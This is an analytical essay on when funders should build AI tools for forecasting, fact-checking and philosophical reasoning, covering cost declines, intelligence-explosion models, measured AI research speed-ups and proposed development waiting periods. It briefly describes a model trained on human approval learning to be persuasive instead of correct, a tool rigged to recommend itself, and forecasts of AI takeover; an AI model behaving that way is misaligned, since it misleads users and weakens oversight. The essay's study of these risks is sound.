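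By Finnveden's standards, a tool can also be too narrow to be worth the effort. One of his examples is software that finds and combines randomised trials of medical treatments, which is close to what Elicit's customers now use it for. Automating that perfectly might do little to improve important decisions overall.

Finnveden still sees some value in gains that last only months. The people who produced them may improve later models faster, and a working demonstration may persuade AI companies and governments to invest. He is unsure that a demonstration would have this effect, because people may judge AI by how clever the latest model seems rather than by a forecasting score.

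### When AI does the development

In April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden revisited the question in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*. If AI systems do most of the research and programming, anyone willing to spend enough on computing could build a strong tool quickly. The scarce resources would then be computing power, users' trust, and ways to check whether a tool's answers are true.

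When AI speeds up some tasks more than others, it changes which early work saves time. Suppose a tool needs 12 months of programming, followed by 6 months of collecting experts' judgements. If AI makes the programming ten times faster but the experts work no faster, the total falls from 18 months to 7.2, and collecting judgements takes 83 per cent of that time. Having all the code written in advance would then save only 1.2 months, compared with 6 for having the judgements already collected.

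Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore recommend starting now on data that people have to produce. A funder could pay experts to record what wise decisions look like, or ask research teams to record their internal discussions so that an AI system can learn how researchers work. Human labelling will also become relatively more expensive as the rest of development gets cheaper.

They also suggest looking for ways a model could improve by practising against itself, as game-playing programs do, while still getting closer to the truth. Finding such a method isn't slow human work, and a later AI system might do it unaided. But a model might be able to learn from the method before it is clever enough to invent it, in which case a person who had the idea first would save the time in between.

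The best tools may need so much computing power that only AI companies, governments and the largest philanthropic funders can build them. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore want people to start persuading those groups now to build them. A small organisation could instead publish tests of other people's tools, which is cheaper than building its own and might push the large developers to improve theirs.

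### Building now or waiting

Suppose a tool costs $4 million to build today and the cost halves every six months, so in a year it will cost $1 million. A funder who builds it now pays $3 million more for 12 extra months of use, or $250,000 for each extra month. If a month of use is worth less than that to the tool's users, it is better to wait.

Waiting saves much more in the first months, while the tool is still expensive, than in the last, a difference the average doesn't show.

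| Funder waits from | Cost falls from | Saving per month |
|---|---|---|
| Now to month 6 | $4 million to $2 million | $333,000 |
| Month 6 to month 12 | $2 million to $1 million | $167,000 |
| Month 12 to month 18 | $1 million to $0.5 million | $83,000 |

A funder who values each month of use at $250,000 does best by building after about five months, when the tool costs $2.2 million and waiting another month would save slightly less than $250,000. Building then leaves the funder about $0.5 million better off than building now or in a year. Those two options are worth the same to the funder.

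Six months may not be the right figure. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell by a factor of 3.23 a year, or by half about every seven months. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the prices developers charge fell more slowly, halving every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, with no clear trend for the most advanced class. This may be partly because the models within each class were also getting better.

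These figures cover only the cost of running models, which is part of the cost of developing a tool. Wages and data may not get cheaper at all. The next table shows how the price of a month changes under different assumptions about the $4 million tool.

| What happens to the cost | Cost after a year | Price of each month gained by building now |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a factor of 9 a year | $0.4 million | $296,000 |
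| Halves every 6 months | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Halves every 1.55 years | $2.6 million | $120,000 |
| Three quarters is human work that gets no cheaper, and the rest halves every 6 months | $3.25 million | $62,500 |

Falling costs alone can't push the price of earlier use above $333,000 a month in this example, because even if the tool will be free in a year, the $4 million pays for 12 months. Other developers' plans matter more than the exact rate at which costs fall. If a company is going to release an equally good free tool in four months, the $4 million pays for only four months of earlier use, or $1 million a month.

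$250,000 a month is far below the $270,000 a day in the example of ten extra researchers. But in this case nobody else is working on the tool, and the funder can be sure the money will produce it.

A funder can also pay for different parts of a tool at different times. Suppose the tool needs $1 million of expert judgements, which take a year to collect, and $3 million of software, which AI systems can write in a few days and which halves in cost every six months. Paying for the software today would save no time, because the tool can't work until the experts have finished. If the funder collects the judgements now and pays for the software in a year, the total is $1.75 million. If the funder waits a year to start, the tool arrives after two years and costs $1.19 million. Collecting the judgements now therefore costs only about $47,000 extra for each month gained.

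### Forecasting has outcomes and investors

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think forecasting will be well suited to automated development, because forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes. They expect many people to want to invest, and good track records to attract users.

Investors have already entered the field. Alexander met a founder who said his company was beating the stock market by 25 per cent with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell. In November 2026, the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported that Prophetlab, a start-up building a general prediction engine, had raised tens of millions, presumably of yuan, in its first funding round.

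Qureshi points out that companies will build forecasters for financial trading but have much less reason to build ones that predict other things well. A ministry, for instance, may want to know what a policy would cause, which is harder to predict than what will happen alongside it. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps the Democrats win.

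One solution is to split the question by other conditions, such as whether the economy was already bad or the country was at war. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Forecasting all of them would be impractical for a person, but an AI system could do it at a somewhat higher computing cost, so the method passes Finnveden's first test. At least one company already does something similar, though Alexander knew of no studies of how well it works.

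The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real election. A benchmark based on this might give developers a target that trading profits don't provide, although skill at predicting a game may not carry over to real policy.

### Philosophy has neither

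Conceptual reasoning means working out questions such as whether a moral theory is sound or what it would take for an AI system to be conscious. Few people will pay for this, so by Forethought's reasoning, funding could make tools for it arrive much sooner. But the answers are extremely hard to check. An evaluator would struggle to tell when a good philosophical assistant had arrived, and so could hardly measure how much time the funding had saved.

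The tools are also harder to build because their output is hard to check. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden warn that people are bad at telling whether an explanation has made something clearer or is merely satisfying. If developers train a model on what people find helpful, it may learn to be persuasive instead of right. The same could happen with very long-range forecasts, whose outcomes arrive too late to train on.

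*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) proposes getting around the lack of known answers by rating arguments instead of conclusions. It is hard to say whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but easier to judge whether a particular objection to it is good, especially alongside the existing arguments on both sides. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but people on opposite sides often agree about which arguments are important. Experts would have to supply the ratings, at least at first, so this looks like slow human work that a funder should start early.

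Current models may not be able to do the rating for them. *ArgBench* (2026) combines 46 existing tasks to test five skills, including finding arguments in a text and writing new ones. Judging an argument's quality was the hardest for the models. Larger models did better, especially at finding arguments, identifying perspectives and reasoning about arguments. General progress may therefore overtake specialised tools for those skills sooner than tools that judge quality.

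General models may become good philosophers without any special effort. A commenter on Forethought's April article noted that philosophical and technical skill have often gone together, as in England, where people both started the Industrial Revolution and invented analytical philosophy. But the commenter doubted that this would continue, because China competes in technology today without a comparable philosophical tradition, and AI systems' abilities are more uneven than people's. If AI gains technical skill without philosophical skill, a good philosophical assistant could arrive very late without deliberate effort, and early work could bring it forward by years.

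The commenter also argued that nobody could be confident of avoiding serious philosophical errors without first understanding what makes philosophy work. One of the two researchers replied that they were aiming for something in between, measures that would help somewhat but still leave a good deal to luck. This seems a realistic goal for a funder too, but it includes no date by which anyone could say the work had succeeded.

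### Speeding up AI in general

Forecasting and reasoning tools might also bring powerful AI forward. As Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge, people disagree about how harmful this would be. If it is harmful, what matters is how much more time people have with the tool before powerful AI arrives:

extra time with the tool = advance of the tool − advance of powerful AI

If a project brings an argument checker forward by 60 days and powerful AI forward by 2, people get 58 more days to use the checker before powerful AI arrives, but 2 fewer days for all other preparation. If it brings both forward by 60 days, they get no extra time with the checker and lose 60 days of other preparation.

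Forethought expects the effect to be very small for tools far from the main work of AI development, such as negotiation software. Such tools might add to the excitement about AI and attract investment, but they would also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. For tools that could help to automate AI research, Forethought accepts that the downside may be considerable and says that funders should weigh it against the benefit of having the tool early.

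Qureshi similarly argues that work on these tools would add little to the billions that companies already spend on building more powerful AI. Christiano estimates that even ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward by only one to four weeks, and a specialised fact-checker would attract far less investment than ChatGPT did. Fact-checkers seem safer to Qureshi than forecasters, because a system that predicts well may also plan well.

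A commenter on Forethought's April article raised a harder problem, which they credited to the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes. Much of good research consists of working out what the problem is, what people already know about it and what follows. Making AI better at this in general may improve its AI research by just as much, though the commenter doubted that the two gains would be quite equal.

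Forethought's answer works well for a harness that only makes forecasts, but less well for training that improves a model's judgement on every subject. That training is also more likely to last. Finnveden's first test favours methods that improve with more computing power, and AI companies can often use those methods for other purposes. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing benchmarks on which progress carries over as little as possible to other tasks. A funder who follows that advice may get a shorter-lived gain.

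### When a poor tool wins people's trust

An early tool can also do harm by being popular, because people trust tools that many others use and adopt the ones they trust. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry that a mediocre tool could become established before better ones exist, especially if its owner has a commercial reason to make it recommend itself and disparage competing tools.

This means that speeding up one tool can delay the adoption of a better one. Suppose a ministry would have bought a good fact-checker in 2029, but a grant helps a mediocre one reach the market in 2027. The ministry signs a four-year contract for the mediocre one and doesn't switch to the good one until 2031. It gets a fact-checker two years earlier, but gets the good one two years later.

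Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden reply that some tool will always be first, and that it isn't clear why an earlier start would make a bad winner more likely. It might even be worse if the people who worry about this left the work to those who don't. They also recommend making tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust.

Their reply is convincing when a rival is about to launch anyway. It is less convincing for a tool that nobody else is building, because starting earlier means the first version runs on a weaker model. Forethought also expects that effort can bring these neglected tools forward the most. Being early is less risky for forecasting tools, since a bad one soon has a bad record that anyone can check. Users might go on trusting a poor philosophical assistant for years.

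Building a good tool for tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, and Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Once AI does the development, anyone with enough computing power, including people who want to mislead, could build a convincing one. That is a reason to get a trustworthy tool into use early, even if a better one would be possible two years later.

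## What a month is worth if AI progress becomes very fast

Getting a tool into use a month early could matter more if AI progress speeds up sharply. Suppose a new AI capability lets criminals run convincing frauds on a large scale, and a fact-checker that would help people spot them comes out a month later. At today's pace, people go without protection against one kind of fraud for a month. In a fast takeoff, the same month might bring several new kinds of fraud and some worse problems too. Faster progress would also make a month harder to gain, however. In the simplest case the two effects cancel out, so a funder's effort to bring a tool forward would be worth no more than it is at today's pace.

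### How AI could speed up its own development

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more of the AI research and so produce still better systems. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models this loop starting when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

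The company would then have 900 times as much research labour, but its progress would speed up by much less, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, which the model holds fixed, and they duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.6 and labour responsible for half of progress, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.8 (30 to the power of 0.3). Thinking 30 times faster gives a larger factor of 5.5 (30 to the power of 0.5), because it involves no duplication. Together they speed up progress by a factor of 15. Forethought chose a lower central value of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

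After that first jump, progress may speed up or slow down. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it doubles. Software here means algorithms, data, harnesses and everything else except extra computing power. In the model,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p measures how strongly the pace responds to extra labour, and is 0.3 in the central case. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so a jump by a factor of 8 cuts this to 11 days. If r is 1.2, the central value, each doubling then takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. If r is 0.6, each takes 15 per cent longer and the explosion fizzles out.

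Forethought's estimate of 1.2 for r began as an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. Forethought raised this to 4 because better algorithms make AI systems more capable as well as cheaper to train. It then lowered the figure to 1.2, mostly because computing power would stop growing and further improvements would get harder to find. Its range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both a quick slowdown and rapid acceleration. Whatever its starting value, r falls towards zero as software approaches its limits, which Forethought guesses are 6 to 16 years of ordinary progress away.

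| Progress at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60 per cent | about 40 per cent |
| 10 years or more | about 20 per cent | about 10 per cent |

Three years of progress in four months is nine times the recent pace, so in the model, a four-month burst at roughly that speed is twice as likely as a whole year at ten times the pace.

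All four chances apply only if AI research becomes fully automated, and they assume that nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe or legal. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little faith in the exact numbers. The model also assumes that computing power stops growing, which probably makes the estimates too low.

### Slower forecasts and newer evidence

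Automation could also speed up progress without setting off an explosion. If r is below 1, each improvement still helps produce the next, but by less each time. The contribution of this feedback loop is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − r), so it is twice as large at r = 0.75 as at r = 0.5. Davidson estimates in *Speed-up calculator* that software progress would become 3.3 times as fast in this case. Total progress would become about 2.1 times as fast, because software accounts for only half of total progress.

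*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) reports a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the specialists and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5 and 18 per cent.

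Those answers are far below Forethought's 60 per cent, but Forethought assumes AI can already do all the research, a much stronger condition than doing well on month-long projects. The survey also set a deadline. It was very small, and the specialists were not a representative sample of AI researchers.

Ege Erdil, who worked on the chess-engine estimate of λ, expects a much smaller explosion, if any. According to Forethought, Erdil and Barnett doubted in 2025 that an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is roughly one year of progress at the recent rate. Forethought expects at least several years' worth. Someone who shares their doubts could still plan mostly for ordinary progress, in which a nine-month lead lasts nine months.

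The newest evidence suggests the opposite. METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

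Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Progress may also be fastest on tasks with clear answers, and many questions a ministry would ask a reasoning tool have no clear answer.

Forecasters still reacted strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to be able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

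Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimates had moved in both directions within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found in February that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, their scenario of a very fast takeoff. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. By November, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Paul Christiano has also become more worried and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

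There is now direct evidence of roughly doubled speed, but only from one company and on one kind of task. Tenfold speed is still a projection from models with guessed inputs. A funder choosing projects today should favor ones worth having at either speed, because nobody can say with much confidence which will apply when the tools are ready.

### Two clocks

Metaculus estimates that a good harness is worth nine months of general progress. We divide that by the pace of progress to find how long the lead lasts in calendar time.

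| Pace of general progress | How long a nine-month lead lasts |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9 months |
| Twice normal, as at Anthropic | 4.5 months |
| Three times normal | 3 months |
| Ten times normal | 27 days |

If AI progress were ten times as fast as normal, the makers would have to move their harness to each new model in days instead of weeks to renew the lead. AI systems could probably do much of that work.

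The table shows the pace of general progress, which is much slower than the pace at which researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress depends on computing power as well as on algorithms, so doubling it through research alone means finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, researchers must get 4 to 9 times as much work done, the square of that speed-up. Ideas also run out faster, which brings Cotra's guess to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. On Cotra's reasoning, if AI made researchers ten times as productive, a nine-month lead would last four and a half months, not 27 days.

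People and institutions outside the laboratories keep to their usual schedules. If a bank's risk committee meets every three months, a nine-month lead at the normal pace covers three meetings, while a 27-day lead has only about a 30 per cent chance of covering one.

Building trust in a forecasting tool also takes calendar time. If the tool predicts events three months away, its users need three months to find out how accurate it was. At ten times the normal speed, general models make two and a half years of progress in that time, so the developer will have long since replaced the tool that was tested. Users could instead judge a tool on questions about the next week, but skill at those may not carry over to longer-range questions. Or they could trust the developer, if it had built up a good record before the takeoff began.

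When AI speeds up a field, the extra effort a funder pays for also saves fewer days. In the example of ten researchers joining a field of 100, the exact advance was 34 days on a two-year project. If AI makes the whole field ten times as fast, the project takes 73 days and the ten researchers save 3.4 days. Employing them for 73 days also costs a tenth as much, about $1 million before paying for the AI systems that help them. The funder could try to spend the full $10 million in that time by adding 100 people instead of ten, which would save 21 days.

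Nobody can usefully hire 100 people for a 73-day project, so the funder would have to buy computing power to run AI researchers instead. AI companies would want the same chips for their own research. The funder might do quite well if they had arranged access in advance, but would probably be too late if they started looking when the takeoff began.

### Which arrives first

The value of a month depends on what happens during it. One way to measure that value is by how much bringing a tool forward raises the chance that it arrives before the danger it helps with. The numbers here are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the uncertainty for any real pair of capabilities.

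Take the fraud capability and the fact-checker again. Let m be the number of months by which we expect the fact-checker to come first, σ the standard deviation of our uncertainty about that gap, and a the advance that a funder can achieve. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, then

chance that the tool comes first = Φ((m + a) ÷ σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If m is zero, the tool comes first half the time without any help.

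If σ is 12 months, a one-month advance raises the chance from 50 to 53.3 per cent, a gain of about 3 percentage points. If progress becomes four times as fast and so shrinks σ to 3 months, a one-month advance raises the chance from 50 to 63.1 per cent, a gain of about 13 points. This arithmetic is correct, and it is the argument for caring about small advances in a fast takeoff.

But if the funder's advance comes from ordinary development work, it also shrinks fourfold, to about a week. The chance then rises to 53.3 per cent, as in the slow case, because it depends only on the ratio of a to σ. Faster AI progress makes the effort more valuable only if the advance doesn't shrink in proportion.

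Some advances save the same amount of time however fast AI is moving. A ministry that takes three months to approve new software will still take about three months, so if officials approve the tool before it is finished, they save all three. Expert judgements that a team has already collected also save the full time it would take to collect them. In the last two rows of the table, a delay would have left the tool three or six months behind the danger, but the funder removes it in advance.

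| What the funder achieves | Gain with σ of 12 months | Gain with σ of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| The tool arrives a month sooner at either speed | 3 points | 13 points |
| The month shrinks to about a week at the higher speed | 3 points | 3 points |
| Officials finish a three-month approval early | 10 points | 34 points |
| A team finishes six months of data collection early | 19 points | 48 points |

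Even an early approval may be useful for only a few weeks if it covers a single version of a tool, because the ministry may have to start again when a new version comes out. To remain useful, the approval would have to cover the developer's way of testing each new version, and that kind of approval is harder to get.

Choosing σ is mostly guesswork, but the forecast date for AI matching superforecasters gives a rough guide. The Forecasting Research Institute's 95 per cent interval for that date was 25 months wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.4 months. If the danger's date were equally uncertain and independent of the tool's, σ would be 9 months and a month's advance would gain about 4 points. But the two dates are probably correlated, because both depend on the same general models. With a correlation of 0.8, σ falls to 4 months and the gain rises to about 10 points.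 So a month can matter a good deal even without a fast takeoff, if the tool and the danger come from the same advances in AI.

An extra month also matters much only if the race is close. With σ at 3 months, a tool expected six months late has a 2 per cent chance of coming first, and an extra month raises that only to 5 per cent. For a tool expected six months early, the month raises the chance from 98 to 99 per cent. A tool held up by slow human work is likely to start well behind in a fast takeoff, because the danger speeds up but the work doesn't. Gaining one month would therefore do little for such a tool, though gaining six might decide whether it comes first.

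### Whether anyone can still act

A tool that arrives before the danger helps only if the people who face the danger use it, believe it and can still act. Suppose a forecaster warns a bank that criminals will be able to break into its payment system in three weeks. If the bank has never used the forecaster, nobody sees the warning. If the bank has used it but doesn't trust it, the managers ask for a second opinion. And if replacing the vulnerable software takes two months, the system will be exposed for more than five weeks even if the managers believe the warning, unless they are willing to shut it down.

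If each of these conditions holds half the time when the earlier ones do, the bank benefits in only one case in eight, and the average gain falls from 13 points to 1.6. A funder who makes sure the bank already uses the forecaster doubles that to 3.3 points, and might do so with a training course and a small contract instead of a new research team.

These conditions are harder to meet when AI advances quickly, because managers have less time to learn each tool. Institutions can hurry when they see the need, as regulators and manufacturers did with COVID-19 vaccines, and AI assistants might shorten their reviews. But the regulators already knew how to judge a vaccine trial, and it is much less clear that a cabinet office would know how to judge an unfamiliar reasoning tool in three weeks.

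### A wait before the next model

A government could instead try to delay the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes principles for a law but still rejects stopping or pausing AI development.

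One of the principles is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company with a much more capable new model could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which Häggström considers hopelessly short (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

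A waiting period can delay some milestones more than others. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement in the models, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer because the effect builds up over several models. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) reports a similar result for superintelligence. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither confirms the other.

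The delay is this short because the company continues its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would follow. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days if research stopped completely during each one, but Gould and Bostock find a delay of 37 days from the 14-day version. Lifland also considers a six-week delay to a single large training run, with other research continuing, and estimates that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

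In the order-of-arrival model, delaying the danger by a month does as much good as bringing the tool forward by a month. The next table compares the two approaches with σ at 3 months and progress four times as fast as normal, assuming the delay affects the danger but not the tool.

| Measure | Time gained | Chance that the tool comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 per cent |
| Ten extra researchers in a field of 100 | 8 days | 54 per cent |
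| 14-day wait, danger comes with superintelligence | 37 days | 66 per cent |
| 60 to 90 day wait, danger comes with full automation of AI research | about 2 months | 75 per cent |
| 60-day wait, danger comes with superintelligence | 126 days | 92 per cent |

The wait gains far more time than the researchers do, both for every tool at once and for the banks and ministries that have to learn to use them. But it would not help against a danger from a model companies have already released. It also needs a law, and developers in countries without one could carry on. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but Gould and Bostock point out that his proposal would fall well short of that.

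The weakest part of the comparison is the assumption that the tool isn't delayed. If the wait makes every new general model arrive later, the tools built on those models also improve later, and some of the gain disappears. Amodei's wording allows for a better result because it restricts using a new model to improve future frontier models, but not using it to make forecasts or check arguments. If a company released the model to toolmakers on the first day of the wait, the toolmakers could move their harnesses to it while the company continued its capability research with the old one.

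In sixty days, a team with a working harness could do this, and a ministry that had already approved the tool could perhaps use it on a few decisions. That would be too little time to collect a year of expert judgements or take a new supplier through a three-month review. If the company kept the model to itself until the wait was over, outside toolmakers would gain nothing from the model existing sooner.
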